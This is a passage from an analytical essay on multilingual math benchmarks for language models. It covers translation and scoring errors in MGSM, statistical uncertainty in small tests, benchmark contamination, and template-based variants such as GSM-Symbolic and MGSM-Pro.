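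In Bengali, models often wrote their answers in Bengali digits, such as ১৮ for 18, while the reference answers were in Arabic numerals. This mismatch was the main reason that Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, scored 45.2% in Bengali and more than 85% in every other language. Peter and colleagues converted the digits one for one. They credit this conversion with raising the model's score to 91.2%, but in their detailed results the improved program raised it to 86.4%, and correcting the questions added the other 4.8 points.

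The same breakdown for GPT-5 in French shows that both kinds of error mattered:

| | Kaggle's program | Improved program |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Corrected questions | 88.0% | 98.4% |

The two kinds of error affect comparisons between models differently. With the improved scoring program, correcting the French questions raised the scores of all eleven models by 7 to 10 points. Replacing the scoring program raised GPT-5's score on the original French questions by 10 points but did not change the scores of the two DeepSeek models, presumably because they wrote numbers in the English way. Under the old program, DeepSeek V3 therefore appeared to be 11 points ahead of GPT-5 in French, when the true difference on those questions was about one point.

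In Peter and colleagues' results for French, the new program raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 8 points and Gemma 3 12B's by 6. These gains don't fit their statement that the program made little difference to Claude 4.5 or, apart from Bengali, to Gemma 3.

There is still no standard way to collect MGSM answers. EvalScope, another program for testing models, asks in English for the answer to be put inside a box command from the typesetting language LaTeX, even when the question is in another language. The box removes the need to search for a keyword, but a model that responds to the English request by reasoning in English is being tested on something different from a model that reasons in Thai.

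Testers usually limit the number of tokens in a reply, so a model may also be cut off before it reaches an answer. The same solution needs more tokens in some languages, and a limit long enough for English could be too short for Thai. With PaLM's tokenizer, the worked examples in the 2022 study averaged 95 tokens in English, 130 in Swahili, 193 in Thai and 199 in Telugu.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, measured this effect on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the German, Thai and Swahili problems. They compared prompting a model in the question's language with translating the question first. The gap between the two methods changed by as much as 57 points depending on the token limit. At tight limits, adjusting for how long text runs in each language could reverse which method scored higher. Some difference remained when the limit was high enough not to matter,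 but they describe it as a difference between prompting methods, not as proof that the models reason worse in some languages.

### The corrected scores

After correcting the questions and the scoring program, Peter and colleagues ran the comparison again. The models and prompts were the same as before. The table gives the original score and then the corrected one:

| Model | English | French | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
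|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 → 99.6 | 82.4 → 98.8 | 90.4 → 98.8 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 92.8 → 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 88.4 → 100.0 | 95.6 → 99.2 | 93.2 → 98.4 | 93.6 → 98.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 → 99.2 | 90.8 → 98.4 | 89.2 → 95.6 | 91.6 → 96.4 | 86.0 → 94.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4 → 100.0 | 86.8 → 98.0 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 86.4 → 91.6 | 85.6 → 93.6 |
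| GPT OSS 20B | 97.6 → 99.6 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 82.4 → 94.8 | 75.6 → 81.2 | 88.4 → 98.0 |

For GPT-5, the gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. The best and worst of the eleven languages were now 1.2 points apart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the three models scored highest in English.

Smaller models still had gaps between languages. GPT OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, missed one question in English and 47 in Swahili. The Swahili questions themselves can't explain most of this difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each missed only four of them. Gemma 3 12B scored 97.2% in English and about 85% in Swahili and Bengali. So some models do transfer poorly between languages, but fewer than the original results suggested, and some of the languages with apparent gaps were the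 wrong ones. The causes of the remaining gaps depend on the languages and on the training data.

The correction matters less for the 2022 results. If 8% of the French questions had been impossible to match to their expected answers, a model that could solve 62.4% of the problems would have scored about 57%. PaLM scored 46.4% in French when it reasoned in French, so other causes must explain most of its deficit.

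### How far the correction can be trusted

Peter and colleagues gave the questions to several models and rechecked a translated question mainly when most of the strong ones had got it wrong. They did not have people reread all the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated each rechecked question from English, and Gemini also checked that the translation kept the relevant facts. If models still could not solve the new version, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English question.

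This procedure can hide a real weakness. Suppose ten Telugu questions were correctly translated but contained constructions that all the leading models misread. The models would fail them, and Gemini would keep rewriting them until the models succeeded. The corrected test would show no gap in Telugu. Unlike the selection in AdvGLUE, which put the surrogate models at a disadvantage, this selection makes strong models look better. They score nearly 100% partly because of how Peter and colleagues chose what to correct.

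The size of this effect is hard to measure. GPT-5 missed 22 of the original Japanese questions and none of the corrected ones, but in principle some of those 22 could have been fair questions that it misinterpreted.

Most of the corrected questions probably were faulty. The German examples are mistranslations, as anyone who reads both languages can confirm. Even with the improved scoring program, GPT-5 scored five points lower on the original French questions than on the Swahili ones. That is hard to explain if the questions were sound, because the model is unlikely to understand French less well than Swahili. The same objection does not apply to the improved scoring program, which leaves the questions unchanged.

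In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied machine translations of five benchmarks, including GSM8K, into languages of the European Union. They had language models mark the errors in each translation, rather than starting from the questions models got wrong. They then estimated how much less often a model answered correctly when the translation had an error, accounting for whether it could answer the English version and for oddities in the English text. A translation error was associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 points. In one Slovene version of a GSM8K problem, feet had become metres, which made the calculation wrong.

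The errors mostly lowered all the models' scores together and hardly changed their order, which fits the pattern in MGSM's French questions. The weak point of Thellmann and colleagues' study is the automatic marking. Professional linguists marked 225 translations for comparison, and the best automatic marker, GPT-5.2, agreed with them only moderately, with an F1 of 0.55. The estimates also concern machine translations, whose mistakes may differ from those of professional translators.

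Gemini's role raises a second doubt, since a model might find text easier if it wrote the text itself. Peter and colleagues consider any such advantage negligible, and the other models they tested gained almost as much as Gemini. With the improved scoring program, the corrected questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over the ten translated languages by 6.1 points, compared with 6.0 for DeepSeek V3, 5.6 for GPT-5 and 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison cannot rule out that language models in general find machine-written Telugu or Swahili easier than text written by people in those languages.

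The procedure also misses mistranslations when models still answer the question correctly. The researchers found the German "Thursday" error only because someone read the question. Similar errors probably remain, though they will have little effect on strong models' scores. The correction would be more convincing if bilingual readers compared all 2,500 translations with the English, without knowing which ones the models had answered incorrectly.

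### What 250 questions can show

MGSM has only 250 questions per language, so chance has a noticeable effect on each score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a random sample of all the questions that someone could have asked. For a share p of correct answers to n questions, the standard error is then

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The results for 250 questions are:

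At 92%: √(0.92 × 0.08 / 250) = 0.017, or 1.7 points

At 98%: √(0.98 × 0.02 / 250) = 0.009, or 0.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. A score of 92% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between about 89% and 95%, and a score of 98% with a true accuracy between about 96% and 99.7%.

This formula works badly near 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all 250 corrected French questions right, which gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out this fault. In simulated tests with 100 questions, they found that such "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For small tests they recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval:

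(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Correct answers | Score | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 of 250 | 92% | 88.6–95.4% | 88.0–94.8% |
| 245 of 250 | 98% | 96.3–99.7% | 95.4–99.1% |
| 250 of 250 | 100% | 100–100% | 98.5–100% |

Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely. As Miller explains, the tester should look at the difference on each question, because some questions are hard for both models. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the models were equally good, each such question would be equally likely to favour either one. With five such questions, the probability that all favour the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. With six, it would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. To meet the usual 5% standard, two models must therefore differ by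 at least six questions, or 2.4 points, in one language, and by more if some questions favour the weaker model.

On the corrected questions, no difference between GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 within a language reaches that size, so the corrected test can't rank them in any single language. It also can't show that GPT-5 is worse in French than in English. It can easily detect the 46-question difference between English and Swahili for GPT OSS 20B, and it can distinguish Gemma 3 27B from Gemini 2.5 Pro in Bengali, where they scored 91.2% and 98.8%.

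Averaging over languages helps less than one might expect. The ten translated versions contain 2,500 questions, but they are all versions of the same 250 problems. A model that finds one of these problems hard in Thai is likely to find it hard in Telugu too. Miller therefore groups the versions of each problem together when he computes the standard error:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

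Here s_ic is the score on version i of problem c, and s̄ is the overall average. The added term grows when a model tends to get the versions of a problem all right or all wrong. For an Anthropic model, adding it raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 points to 1.62. The 2,500 answers therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones would have (2,500 × (0.86 / 1.62)²). Both standard errors would be smaller for a model with a score near 100%, but the one without the added term would still usually be too small.

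### Scores from 2026

The corrected dataset is public as MGSM-Rev2, and researchers have begun to use it. *AdaMame* (2026), which presents a way of training models to reason in several languages, reports that between 22 and 46 of the 250 questions in each of five languages differ from the original MGSM. At the upper end, nearly a fifth of the questions in a language are new or reworded, so a score on MGSM-Rev2 is not comparable with an older score on MGSM.

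The broadest set of new scores is in *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026), for a dataset it calls "MGSMv2". This is probably MGSM-Rev2. GPT OSS 20B scores 95.2% on it, close to the 95.8% that it averaged over the ten translated languages on the corrected questions of Peter and colleagues. On the original questions, the same average was 89.5% even with the improved scoring program. The table lists each model's average accuracy outside English, and the cross-lingual transfer gap that the paper reports for it:

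| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.3% | 99.1–99.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.2% | 97.7–98.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 97.0% | 96.4–97.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 95.2% | 94.6–95.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3% | 92.6–94.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 88.6% | 87.6–89.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 79.4% | 77.9–80.8 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.9% | 24.6–27.4 | 24.7 |

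The gap nearly disappears for the strongest models but is still large for small ones, which agrees with the results of Peter and colleagues. The intervals are probably too narrow to support general conclusions. The interval for GPT OSS 20B is ±0.6 points, but even 2,500 independent questions would give about ±0.8. The intervals may cover only how much scores vary between runs on these questions, and not how much they would change with a different set of 250 problems.

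Reasoning made a much larger difference than language for some models. With its reasoning mode off, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 98.2% to 55.6%, but its gap was still only 2.8 points, so it must have done nearly as badly in English. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.5% with minimal reasoning, again with almost no gap. As with PaLM's direct answers in 2022, a low MGSM score may mean that a model has not worked through the problem. Without the English score for comparison, it is weak evidence about the model's command of the language.

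The original MGSM remains in use, mostly for smaller models and for base models, which have had pretraining but little or no further training. LLM Reference's *MGSM* lists developers' own figures, from 16.2% for a very small IBM model to 87.0% for a base version of Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Some developers gave their models eight worked examples and others gave none, and one developer, OVHcloud, tested one model in seven languages and another in eleven. The list ranks all these scores together, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little.

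MGSM can hardly measure differences between the strongest models any more. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived its version of the benchmark and warns that it may soon be unable to distinguish between models. No MGSM-Rev2 scores seem to have been published for the leading models of autumn 2026, and scores of 99% or more would not distinguish them from Gemini 3 Flash. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changes the names and numbers in the problems, which can test whether a model has memorised the old versions. But the arithmetic is still at primary-school level, so a model that solves it in eleven languages may have larger gaps between languages on harder problems.

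## Overfitting to fixed test questions

GSM8K, the English dataset that MGSM takes its problems from, has been online with its answers since 2021. It has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, and developers often report their score on it when they release a model. A public test like this can lose its value even if nobody tries to cheat.

### How a public test wears out

The simplest cause is contamination. Many developers delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but a translated or reworded copy can get past this filter.

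Training on near-copies of test questions has a similar harmful effect, even if the questions themselves never leak. A developer can collect problems that resemble GSM8K's, or have another model write thousands of them. The resulting model may be good at short word problems with whole-number answers but weaker on problems from other sources.

Choosing the best of many versions by their scores on the same test questions also inflates the winning score, as in the example of the 100 versions tested on SST-2. If 100 versions each had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score among them on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would be up to about 2.8 points too high on average. Selection on this scale could explain a drop of two or three points on new questions, but is unlikely to explain a drop of eight.

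### A fresh test of the same difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured this inflation in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write a new test, GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one with a given number of steps.

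A second person then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any where the two answers differed. This reduced 2,108 problems to 1,419, and a further audit left 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the team removed more problems until the answer sizes matched, which left 1,205.

To check that GSM1k resembled GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. The participants picked the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In another test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GSM1k may therefore be slightly easier, in which case the drop in a model's score from GSM8K to GSM1k would understate how much overfitting had inflated its GSM8K score.

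In the revised paper, the largest drop is about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had little or no drop. The difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points here, so chance could explain a small drop in one model but is less likely to explain the same drop throughout a family. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new questions, which suggests that their developers had targeted the benchmark.

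A model whose score dropped could still solve problems it had not memorised. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

### Evidence that the questions leaked

The same study looked for signs of copying. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text from its training data than to similar text it has not seen. For each GSM8K test question, Zhang and colleagues computed the average log-probability per character:

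L = (1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Dividing by c makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

Models with higher values of L tended to have larger drops. The abstract reports a squared rank correlation of 0.36, but the main text gives 0.36 as the correlation itself. The main text's version is more consistent with the paper's value for Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, which is 0.29. A correlation of 0.36 is modest and leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

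For example, Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest L and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their drops were similar. The Llemma models had high L and almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B, had one of the largest drops but a fairly low L. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. A few leaked questions may therefore not cause overfitting, and a model can overfit without having seen any test questions.

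Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k but promised to release it by June 2025. Once a new test is public, it can have the same problems as the old one.

### One problem, many versions

Templates make new questions easier to produce. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly from Apple, replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K test questions with variables and generated 50 versions of each question. They treated the result as 50 tests of 100 questions each.

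In one question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls the tube contains:

balls = total − (blocks + animals + rings)

The template gives a range for each number: 5 to 100 for the blocks, animals and rings, 100 to 500 for the total, and 85 to 200 for the answer. Sampling it twice could give these versions:

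| Version | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| First sample | 47 | 86 | 58 | 319 | 128 |
| Second sample | 12 | 30 | 17 | 154 | 95 |

Other templates need extra conditions, such as one number dividing another exactly. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten samples from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

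They also made harder templates by adding clauses. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, or $31 in total. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second added clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

Five of the 25 models show the range of results. The last column gives results for versions of the questions with an added clause that should not change the answer.

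| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in GSM8K questions made little difference to scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesise that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solutions from their training data.

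Some entries in their full results look like copying errors. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version have the same score (74.6%) and standard deviation on the new questions, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals.

### Chance, or larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that a model's score varied between the 50 tests. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) reply in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will show such variation. For an accuracy of 79% on 100 independent questions, the standard error is 4.1 points. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of only 3.0 points, probably because all 50 tests used the same templates, some of which it nearly always solved. With that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of 50 scores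 would typically be about 13 points apart.

Chance also affects the comparison with the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it, but it comes from only 100 questions. Gemma's 87 correct answers give a 95% Wilson interval from 79.0% to 92.2%, and its new score of 79.1% falls just inside. In a later version of their paper, they accept that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, though they do not think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

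The toy template cannot generate the question it came from, because its ranges leave out the original total of 62 and the original answer of 14. Its numbers also tend to be larger than the original ones, and Ivanova and colleagues found that two of the tested models made more mistakes in plain addition as the numbers grew and as more digits had to be carried.

From these results they estimated how often each model would get all three steps of the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

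This is one template out of 100, and the estimate for Phi-3.5-mini seems too pessimistic. It implies that the model would get the arithmetic wrong 13% of the time even with the smaller numbers, yet the model's total error rate on the original questions, counting every kind of error, was only 12%. The comparison makes larger numbers a plausible cause of the drop but doesn't show how much of it they explain.

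Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the whole dataset and confirmed that its questions contain larger whole numbers than the original questions. The share of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly, but they measured this by counting digits in the answers.

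To separate the effect of larger numbers from that of a new version, Długosz and colleagues fitted this model to the answers of each of 20 open language models:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·V + c·γ + uₜ

P is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and uₜ is the difficulty of template t. Including uₜ lets the analysis compare each original with its own versions. γ, the load of numbers, is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the question. For the toy problem, γ is 5.1 in the original, 7.9 in the first sample and 6.0 in the second. If b is still negative once γ is included, the drop has some cause other than the size of the numbers.

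Without γ, the change between original and new versions was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one such result, although the models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. Drops in the other 12 may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to detect small ones. Including γ removed the significance in four of the eight.

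The eight models then answered with different prompts, including some that had the model write a short Python program so that a computer did the sums. When the models wrote programs, large numbers no longer had a significant effect. Phi-2's drop remained after two rewordings of the worked examples but disappeared when it wrote code, which suggests weak arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data for only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a Mistral model trained for mathematics. They acknowledge that sensitivity to prompt format could produce similar results.

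### Clauses that should change nothing

In GSM-Symbolic, accuracy fell most when problems included irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Larger numbers are unlikely to explain these answers, because the arithmetic is otherwise correct. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question in the prompt. Scores barely changed for several models, though some weaker models improved considerably.

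Another objection is that the supposedly irrelevant clauses may be relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new trial with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with these clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable replacements. These produced almost the same drop in accuracy as in the original paper.

GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets had been reviewed and confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That changes his points total, so a model that took it into account would be marked wrong for a correct answer. On the 117 approved questions, the three models' scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

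Like Peter and colleagues' correction of MGSM, the filter may also have removed fair questions that expose a weakness the models share. Claude Opus 4.6, the other judge, approved 36% of the questions, compared with the first judge's 12%, and the two agreed only a little more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.32). The drop also vanished on the questions Opus approved, which is somewhat reassuring, but people did not judge the clauses for either selection. The kiwi question needs no such filter because small kiwis still count toward the total.

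### Problems built by an algorithm

GSM-Symbolic can change the numbers in a problem, but each template keeps its story and, apart from the added clauses, its steps. *DyVal* (2023), a method in the PromptBench library, generates the structure as well. It starts from a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they began. In an arithmetic problem, some points can hold numbers and others operations:

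a = 3, b = 5, c = a + b, d = 2, e = c × d

The program follows the arrows to compute the answer, e = 16, and turns each point into a sentence. It can vary the order of the sentences, so a model must work out which value it needs first. Longer chains of operations make harder problems, so testers can choose the difficulty in advance.

Such a generator makes exact copies unlikely. A graph with eight starting numbers from 1 to 10 and seven operations, each of three possible kinds, allows 10⁸ × 3⁷ (about 219 billion) combinations. The program also computes each answer, so errors in the answer key are less likely than when people write it, although a badly worded sentence can still mislead.

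New numbers do not make a type of problem unfamiliar, though. A developer can use the same generator to make training data, and *DyVal* includes an experiment that finetunes models on generated problems. Problems stated point by point also do not test whether a model can turn a story into a calculation, which is much of what GSM8K requires.

### New versions in nine languages

*MGSM-Pro* extends the template method to English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. The last four come from AfriMGSM, which translated the same problems into African languages. The dataset uses 248 of the 250 problems, because the other two have all their numbers written as words and the templates vary only digits.

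In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. A new version might change the 16 eggs to 23 and the price to $5 but keep "three" and "four", which makes the answer $80. In the irrelevant sentence for this problem, Janet's uncle brings her 41 apples every week.

The researchers changed the names, the numbers or both, each with and without an irrelevant sentence. This gave six variants with five versions of every problem, a total of 66,960 questions. Native speakers supplied local names, such as Zainabu for Carla in Swahili. They also checked the templates Gemini 2.0 Flash had produced, and corrected 4% to 9% of them in Chinese, French and Japanese but about 70% in each African language.

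These are the average scores over the nine languages for ten of the 18 models tested:

| Model | Original | New names, irrelevant sentence | New numbers | New numbers, irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2% | 88.4% | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 83.0% | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9% | 81.3% | 76.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 79.5% | 75.9% | 75.0% |
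| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6% | 75.9% | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 80.2% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 76.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 79.1% | 75.1% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6% | 67.0% | 59.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58.9% | 55.0% | 55.6% | 52.1% |

Changing only the names barely affected scores. Changing the numbers lowered GPT-4.1's score by 13.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.7, but Gemini 3.0 Pro's by only 4.0. Model size predicted these drops poorly, since larger models lost more within the Gemma 3 family, while the larger GPT OSS model lost less than the smaller one.

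The irrelevant sentences lowered scores far less than Apple's did. They are like the sentence about the uncle's apples, which has nothing to do with the sale of eggs, whereas Apple's clauses describe the things being counted. Putting eight ordinary worked examples in the prompt also helped GPT OSS 20B, the only model tested with them. Its average rose by 5.3 points on problems with new names and an irrelevant sentence, but by only 0.8 on the original problems.

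The next table gives the number of points that four models lost when only the numbers changed:

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7 | 14.9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| French | 14.0 | 12.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Japanese | 11.8 | 12.3 | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| Swahili | 11.2 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Amharic | 10.9 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
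| Igbo | 12.9 | 20.5 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| Yoruba | 14.2 | 12.8 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Twi | 13.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 7.2 |

*MGSM-Pro* concludes that models are less robust in low-resource languages. Most models are less robust in Igbo, Yoruba and Twi, but the pattern doesn't hold for all low-resource languages. When questions were given new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, the five proprietary models lost an average of 10.7 points in English, compared with 8.2 in Swahili and 8.8 in Amharic.

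Changing the questions also changed the models' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third to seventh when the questions had new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. It ranked third in the low-resource languages but twelfth in the others.

The researchers recommend testing five versions of each problem, partly because their confidence intervals were about twice as wide with three. Most of that difference comes from the usual formula for small samples, which gives the same ratio if the scores vary equally in both cases. The intervals therefore seem to account for the variation between versions but not for the choice of the 248 problems.

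### What caused the drops

A model that has memorised $18 as the answer to the question about Janet will do worse when the numbers change. A model that understands the problem but multiplies large numbers badly will also do worse. If the template is faulty, scores will fall because correct solutions will be marked wrong. The steady scores with new names don't show which explanation is right, because a memorised $18 is still correct if Janet becomes Zainabu.

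A tester can rule out harder arithmetic as the cause of a drop in accuracy by keeping the new numbers similar in size to the old ones, as Zhang and colleagues did for answers, or by letting the model use a calculator. To rule out faulty templates, the tester can check that each template reproduces its original question and have people solve a sample of the new versions without seeing the answer key. If accuracy still drops after these checks, memorisation becomes the more likely cause. Wrong answers could provide more direct evidence, since a model that still answers $18 for 23 eggs at $5 is probably repeating the original answer.

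*MGSM-Pro* describes no attempt to keep the new numbers close to the old ones in size. It does include a classification of errors on the problems with new numbers, made by GPT-5.4, in which one answer can have several kinds of error:

| | Linguistic | Logical | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 0.8% | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twi | 39.2% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3, English | 1.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
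| DeepSeek V3, Twi | 62.0% | 52.4% | 3.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 17% of the English questions wrong, and nearly all of those answers contained an arithmetic error. Changing the numbers also lowered its score by a similar amount in every language, between 10.9 and 14.2 points. Harder arithmetic would produce this pattern, because the prompt told the models to reason in English even when the question was in another language. Memorisation may still have helped on the original questions, where the model could have recalled answers it would otherwise have miscalculated.

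DeepSeek V3's linguistic errors stayed below 10% in English, Chinese, French and Japanese but reached 62% in Twi. These errors explain its low Twi score better than they explain the drop after the numbers were changed, since it already got 52% of the original Twi questions wrong. Errors on the original questions were not classified, so it is impossible to tell how many of the linguistic errors appeared only after the change.

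Two people each checked GPT-5.4's judgements of Gemini's errors in Chinese and Yoruba. The paper reports agreement above 96% in every case, but its detailed figures fall as low as about 91%, for logical errors in Yoruba. The checkers decided whether they agreed with each existing judgement, which tends to produce higher agreement than judging the errors independently.

The original questions seem to contain some of MGSM's old translation errors. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored higher on them in Swahili (97.6%) than in French (90.7%), the same unexpected pattern that led Peter and colleagues to the faults in the French version. An error in the wording would lower scores on both the original and new versions of a question, so it should affect the drop between them less than the scores themselves.

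### Newer models

The drops are smaller in some newer models but have not disappeared. When the questions used new numbers, Gemini 3.0 Pro's score fell a third as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Qwen 3.5 27B, from 2026, lost 4.6 points in English, falling from 98.4% to 93.8%, and lost 4.3 points in Igbo, 5.3 in Yoruba and 6.2 in Twi. Its predecessor, Qwen 3 32B, lost only 1.4 points in English, though it started from a lower score.

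These figures probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the minimum. A model that checks its sums at length should make fewer arithmetic errors, which were Gemini 2.5 Flash's most common mistakes in English. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested Claude Opus 4.6, another 2026 model, but it measured the effect of irrelevant clauses, not of changing the numbers. Running MGSM-Pro with full reasoning, and with new numbers no larger than the originals, would show whether there is still a drop that memorisation might explain.

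## What predicts performance in a new language

Most languages have no version of MGSM, so developers who want to use a model in one of them have to estimate its performance from tests in other languages. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of models and languages that would make such estimates possible. They compared models on matched arithmetic problems in 15 languages, then tested whether the pattern in the scores could predict performance in a language they had left out.

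### Thirty thousand matched problems

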